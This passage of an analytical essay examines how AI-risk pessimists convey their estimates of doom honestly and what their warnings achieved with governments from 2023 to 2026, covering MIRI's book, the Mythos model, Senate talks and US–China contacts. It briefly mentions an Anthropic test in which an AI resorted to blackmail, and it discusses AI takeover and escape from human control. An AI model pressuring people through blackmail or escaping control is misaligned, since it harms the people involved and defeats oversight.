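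They also disagreed about why Washington had become more interested. Shlegeris credited almost all of the increase to more capable AI. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people were responsible for much of the progress since. AI improved and advocates grew bolder over the same period, so it is hard to separate their effects using anecdotes.

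### What an honest speaker still has to choose

Candour rules out false reassurance, but it leaves a speaker with many decisions. Suppose someone puts p(doom) at 95%, because they are almost sure that somebody will build superintelligence with present methods and that everyone will then die. They could truthfully express this in several ways, and each could mislead:

| What the speaker says | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
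|---|---|
| "AI will almost certainly kill us all, and we should make our peace with that." | Nothing could change the outcome. |
| "If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, we will almost surely die, so governments must forbid it." | The speaker expects governments to act. |
| "I put the chance of doom at 95%, though most researchers put it far lower." | The speaker isn't really sure, so there is no hurry. |

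The resigned version reports the forecast accurately, but its advice to make peace with the forecast is not a belief about AI. The same speaker also thinks an effective treaty would greatly reduce the danger, which a listener who hears only resignation never learns. Ladish showed in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that someone can accept a very grim forecast and recommend a different attitude, so honesty about the forecast can't excuse the choice of attitude.

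With the conditional version, listeners learn about the remedy but not about the speaker's doubt that anyone will use it. Mentioning other researchers helps listeners judge how far to trust the number. For example, a listener who gives the median researcher's 5% nine times as much weight as this speaker's 95% will settle on 14%. A listener who assumes that all experts agree with the speaker may accept 95%.

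Leahy and Gabe's strict standard therefore applies to pessimists too. If leaving something out counts as lying when it predictably creates a false belief, then a pessimist who lets an audience think that a 95% chance of doom is the normal expert view is lying. Soares's advice to cite Nobel laureates and leading researchers is fair when the claim is that AI poses a real danger, but citing them to support near-certainty would be misleading, because few of them share it.

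With a little more time, the speaker can avoid all these mistakes:

> I think superintelligence built with present methods would almost surely kill us. Most researchers think that is much less likely. Governments could stop anyone from building it. I doubt they will, but I want them to try.

Saying all this takes about fifteen seconds. It is more candid than any of the shorter versions, and it answers the complaints that pessimists offer no remedy and sound defeatist, without lowering their stated probability of doom. It can't satisfy critics who want pessimists to give a lower probability or keep quiet in public. The appeal to honesty is decisive against the demand for a lower probability but weaker against the request for silence, because ignoring a podcast invitation isn't lying. To answer that request, pessimists must argue that the public needs to know.

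A book title has no room for three sentences, so *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the condition and drops the disagreement among experts. Bensinger thought the endorsements would have been much less effective under a vaguer title such as *The AI Crucible*. Soares also asked his friend from the SB 1047 effort which endorsements would most impress people in Washington. Both were thinking about how an audience would react, which isn't dishonest.

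MIRI made many choices of this kind in its 2024 strategy. It planned a short, powerful book for general readers and put the complications in an online reference. It decided not to invest in protests or in demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a prominent spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. AI companies make similar choices. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of an exercise involving blackmail by an AI was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers. A real result can be honest evidence even if researchers looked for a dramatic one, as long as they explain how they got it.

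Critics of AI development also disagree about how much of their anger to express. In the replies to Soares, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that courage should extend to calling the people who build advanced AI evil, and that the public won't believe in the danger if those warning of it stay polite. Others thought those people were contributing to an atrocity but didn't want to condemn their whole characters. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that this kind of talk, particularly a comparison with the Nazis, did not make him want to engage with the people using it. Miller may have been sincere, but that doesn't show it was wise to say what he did.

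### Moderates are being honest too

Someone who sincerely puts the chance of doom at 10% or 30% is being as honest as a pessimist who says 95%. One reader who disagreed with Soares on many points endorsed his advice about confidence, but didn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. That reader's own "obvious and sensible" position was that AI poses a real threat to human survival and that society should do more about it.

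Another commenter, who put the risk at about 25%, said they could not honestly tell officials that the situation "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop they wanted, because at 25% a badly designed halt might leave the world worse off. They compared such an unspecified call to that of Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime had to end, which was true in a sense, without saying what would replace it. But they agreed that moderates often forget to say they wish nobody were taking the risk at all, and promised to say so more consistently.

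Pessimists sometimes suspect that such people are hiding something. In 2026 Bensinger accused Anthropic and people around Open Philanthropy of a "candor gap". Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but only when an interviewer asked. Few outsiders would know that this might mean human extinction. Amodei had also described long-term risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", although he expected very powerful AI within years. Bensinger thought people should judge a company by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible it makes each one, rather than by its most alarming paragraph.

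Scott Alexander replied that these people "genuinely believe something different from you", which was why they hadn't called the situation hopeless. Bensinger said he had never asked them to call it hopeless. A company can believe it has a good chance of solving alignment and still put a plain warning on its front page. This is a fair demand, and moderates can meet it by stating their own estimate clearly instead of adopting his. The critic also has to know what moderates believe, which is more difficult than it seems.

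After the philosopher William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger took him to be fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris, who knew MacAskill's views better, told Bensinger that this was wrong. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, thought that was far too high and considered the companies reckless. Bensinger apologised for any misunderstanding, but still thought the review had played down these worries and would mislead most readers.

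Shlegeris answered that the book had invited this response by making its central claim that superintelligence on current trends would very probably kill everyone, which he and MacAskill both rejected. He said it could instead have emphasised weaker claims that they largely agreed with, such as that the companies are irresponsible and that governments should get much more involved. Bensinger said that agreement on such points mattered overwhelmingly more to him than whether the risk was 20–50% or much worse, and that he would have liked MacAskill to emphasise them too. A pessimist who shares that priority could open with the points of agreement and give the 95% estimate when asked, without concealing anything.

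## What alarm has won from governments

Pessimists can also defend blunt warnings by pointing to their results. When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in TIME magazine in March 2023, few senior politicians spoke publicly about AI causing human extinction. By the end of 2026, American senators had negotiated over a bill on catastrophic risks, the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI safety at two meetings, and a leading Communist Party journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival. Warnings of doom may have contributed to these changes, but many of those who gave them were far from certain of doom, and officials often acted soon after AI had done something alarming.

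### From TIME magazine to Bletchley Park

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article in response to an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, so six months would achieve little. He wanted an indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and wrote that everyone would die without one. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of the chips needed for training and cap the computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of war.

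His friends had given him a little hope by describing how people outside the industry reacted when they first heard about the risk. They usually said "maybe we should not build AGI, then", which he found saner than what he had heard from the industry in 20 years. He thought such people deserved to know how bad the situation was.

The day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about its prediction. Some people in the room laughed, and she replied that the administration already had a process for dealing with AI's risks. The question gave Yudkowsky's claim a national audience, but no policy followed from it.

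People who already worried about AI disagreed about whether the article had helped. One expected it to alienate the public, while another had noticed friends and relatives starting to worry without prompting. Much of the argument was about airstrikes. One critic thought it insane to threaten a nuclear power's data centres if the risk of extinction was below 20%, and a defender replied that even 15% should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Someone else predicted that Yudkowsky's reputation would soon affect everyone else's less, because so many well-known people had begun to speak about the risk.

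The next major warning came mostly from other people. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Senior researchers widely endorsed it, as MIRI points out, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 5% or at 95% could honestly sign it.

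Just over a week later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not commit them to any particular rule.

The extinction statement doesn't fully explain the summit, because Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies a few days before it appeared. Alarm also reached the government through Ian Hogarth, an investor it chose in June to lead its new AI taskforce, two months after he had published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute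 is probably the most durable result of the warnings of 2023, and neither the statement nor Hogarth's appointment required anyone to believe that doom was near-certain.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had more legal force. It told AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

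### Briefings in Britain and responses to the 2025 book

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, took the warning to legislators. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff member Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures, most of whom knew little about the subject. ControlAI asked legislators to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its campaign statement cited the extinction warning that Nobel laureates and company heads had signed but gave no probability of its own. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had added their names.

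This is better evidence than most that a warning can move politicians, because AI did not become more dangerous between the start of a meeting and a member's decision to sign. But members who agreed to a meeting may have been unusually open to the message, and backbenchers risk little by signing. The Labour Party promised binding rules on the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its ministers had still not introduced a bill when the hundredth parliamentarian signed.

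American officials were more guarded about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does claim that doom is near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Soares found that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. They may still act on what they read, but outsiders cannot check. When a critic asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how it could tell, an employee said the book felt like a "slam dunk" but did not say what it had changed.

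The book did not visibly change the Trump administration's course. About seven months after publication, administration officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would have required AI companies to be more open about safety, according to Platformer.

### Mythos and the order Trump did not sign

The administration had treated fear of AI as a mistake from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an atmosphere of fear.

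The tone changed in spring 2026, which Platformer attributes to Anthropic's model Mythos. Mythos was so good at exploiting software weaknesses that the government considered it a national security risk. In April Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to it, and the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. By early May officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release, much like the system Trump had abolished, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their new models.

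The timing supports this. About 15 months passed between Vance's speech and the change of tone. If warnings alone had gradually worn officials down, the change could have come in any of those months, so the chance of it coming in the month after Mythos was only about 7%. If Mythos caused the change, the chance was perhaps 50%. On those rough figures, the timing favours Mythos as the cause by about seven to one.

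Mythos made officials worry about hacking, however, and someone can want to inspect a dangerous hacking tool while still thinking Yudkowsky is absurd. Earlier warnings had also left officials with a testing body, so they did not have to create one in a hurry. The Commerce Department office that took on the new reviews, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute under a new name.

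They did not get a binding rule either. On 21 May, Trump cancelled a planned executive order on AI safety hours before the signing ceremony, according to X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026). Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had intervened against it. Even an ability that frightened the government's security officials led mainly to voluntary cooperation.

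### Coxon's resignation and the Senate talks

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

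Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Neither man claimed that doom was near-certain. People paid attention largely because of where they worked. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, and credits the post with uniting three senators behind one bill after Congress had ignored similar warnings from Hinton and others. It says Hubinger's public agreement was decisive because lawmakers could not easily dismiss a serving head of alignment as an activist.

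The dates do not fit this story very well. Two days after the resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold published *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Senators are unlikely to have started negotiating, settled their differences and fallen out again within three days, so the talks almost certainly began before Coxon resigned, though his post may have added urgency.

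The senators had not agreed on a bill either. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 14 September that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was still negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the proposal they were discussing, the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model.

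Trump said the same day that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign such a bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the senators still had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Democrats continued to make their own proposals. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles for regulation that the senior Democrat on the commerce committee released on 7 October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The News International counts more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress, none of which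 became law.

California has done more. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their report influenced a narrower law that he signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This somewhat supports Soares's view that a failed bill can change the later debate. But the law is mild, as Soares's friend who had helped draft SB 1047 would have advised, and it falls far short of a halt.

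### Requests from the laboratories for a way to slow down

People inside the laboratories also asked the government for help. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Under this plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), so that outsiders could check their work.

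About 1,300 employees of the major Western laboratories signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467* and notes that the signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, as well as senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. The statement describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, but does not quantify that risk or mention extinction. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

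This is close to MIRI's "off switch", except that the signatories want governments to be able to control the field's speed rather than stop it. Both groups want the means in place before anyone has to decide whether to use them. By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk were all backing pacing the frontier. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, called the phrase "incredibly hollow", which is fair as long as the companies keep racing while they wait for the tools.

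### Trump, Xi and the *Qiushi* essay

Trump's reaction to the September warnings was mostly hostile. Besides calling them a hoax, he said robots would not attack humans any time soon, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports. On 22 September he told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

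Four days later, his government and China's agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that their Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The channel might be valuable if an AI system attacked computers in both countries, but it does not limit what either country may build.

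The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By November he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to Previty's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Since this was now his name for AI in general, the remark doesn't show that he had considered the pessimists' argument and rejected it. But the new name may make their argument harder to explain, because a treaty against superintelligence could sound like a treaty against all AI.

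When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Only his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave any detail, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule is sensible for armies, but it would not stop a company from building a superintelligence it could not control.

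The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the Anthropic researchers' warnings attracted attention in China, but that policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). China rejected some of the American talk of extinction as "fearmongering".

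On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. It warned that such an AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet with that much authority had used stronger words about existential risk. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

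### Whether near-certainty made the difference

The table sets some of the main official steps beside what came shortly before them.

| Official step | Recent warnings | Recent events in AI | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Extinction statement, with no probability | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Companies had to share test results until January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Extinction statement, with no probability | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None |
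| Early government access to new models, May 2026 | Many, none clearly decisive | Mythos | None, as companies volunteered |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Coxon ("could"), Hubinger (over 10%) | AI agents breaching computer systems | No agreed bill by 29 September |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Coxon ("could"), Hubinger (over 10%) | AI agents breaching computer systems | An agreement to set up the channel |

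None of the specific warnings in the table claimed that doom was near-certain. Each step also followed a striking advance or accident, so the table can't show that even these moderate warnings caused it. The Senate talks probably began before Coxon and Hubinger spoke.

Pessimists can answer that their influence was indirect, because their early blunt speech widened the Overton window. In their view, Hubinger could say "over 10%" and sound like a responsible scientist because three years earlier Yudkowsky had talked about everyone dying, when it sounded ridiculous, and put up with being laughed at. If so, pessimists deserve some of the credit for what moderates achieved, even though no official ever cited a figure of 95%.

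There is some evidence for this. In 2023 people working on policy resisted printing the word "extinction", and by 2026 senators were negotiating during a national argument about it. *Pacing the Frontier* resembles a request that MIRI had made more than two years earlier. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic.

But other people also helped shift the Overton window. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement the same month. Millions of people were using ChatGPT by then and could see that AI was improving. Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, before its public statements became so pessimistic, so his career shows the influence of its research rather than of its near-certainty about doom. In the experiments on radical and moderate campaign groups, a radical agenda alone did not make the moderates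 more popular.

The rival account, that events moved governments to act, better explains why an administration that had ignored years of warnings changed its tone within weeks of Mythos. It is weaker on what officials did next, because they responded with tests, institutes and incident channels that people worried about AI had been proposing for years. A reasonable guess is that events mostly determined when officials acted, and earlier warnings helped determine what they did. People who put the risk at 10% could have made most of those warnings and proposals.

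Pessimists who think only a worldwide halt will save humanity have another reason to be dissatisfied with the record. Someone who wants safety tests can count several partial successes since 2023, but none of these steps prevents a company from training a larger model. MIRI expected ordinary political bargaining to produce such weak measures, and so far it has been right, but its blunter approach has not produced a halt either.

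### How talk of AI's power attracted builders

Warnings may also have made the problem worse. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who wants OpenAI shut down, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

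Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but the DeepMind story has some truth to it. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel became one of the company's first backers. Concern about AI's dangers also helped bring Musk into the field, and he later co-founded OpenAI.

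These examples show the difficulty with widening the Overton window. Persuading people to take the danger of superintelligence seriously also persuades them to take seriously the possibility of building it. Investors and engineers can act on that possibility much faster than governments can act on the danger, and the results may last longer. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, while DeepMind and OpenAI are still building AI.

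It is hard to say how much time humanity lost. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012 for reasons that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky, and large companies would have noticed without him. If DeepMind had found no early money, its founders might have joined Google sooner and done similar work there. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else also seems too strong, given that other people invented the methods.

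Little of this harm came from claims that doom is near-certain. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, years before the "death with dignity" post. Early talk about how powerful AI could become attracted their founders, and MIRI itself had begun as an attempt to build such AI. Investors are unlikely to learn anything new from another pessimistic podcast now that AI companies are among the most valuable in the world.

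Alarm could still lead governments to race for superintelligence, though near-certainty about doom might make them less likely to. Suppose a government thinks that whoever controls superintelligence first will dominate the world. If its advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, it may decide to race for the 90% chance of success. If they put it at 95%, the chance of success is only 5%, and racing looks foolish. So a government that fully believed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have less reason to race than one that believed Hubinger.

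Alarm could backfire if officials believe only half of the message. Musk and Altman accepted that AI could be enormously powerful and very dangerous, but thought they could make it safer by building it themselves. Officials who reason the same way will take a warning about superintelligence as a reason to get it first.
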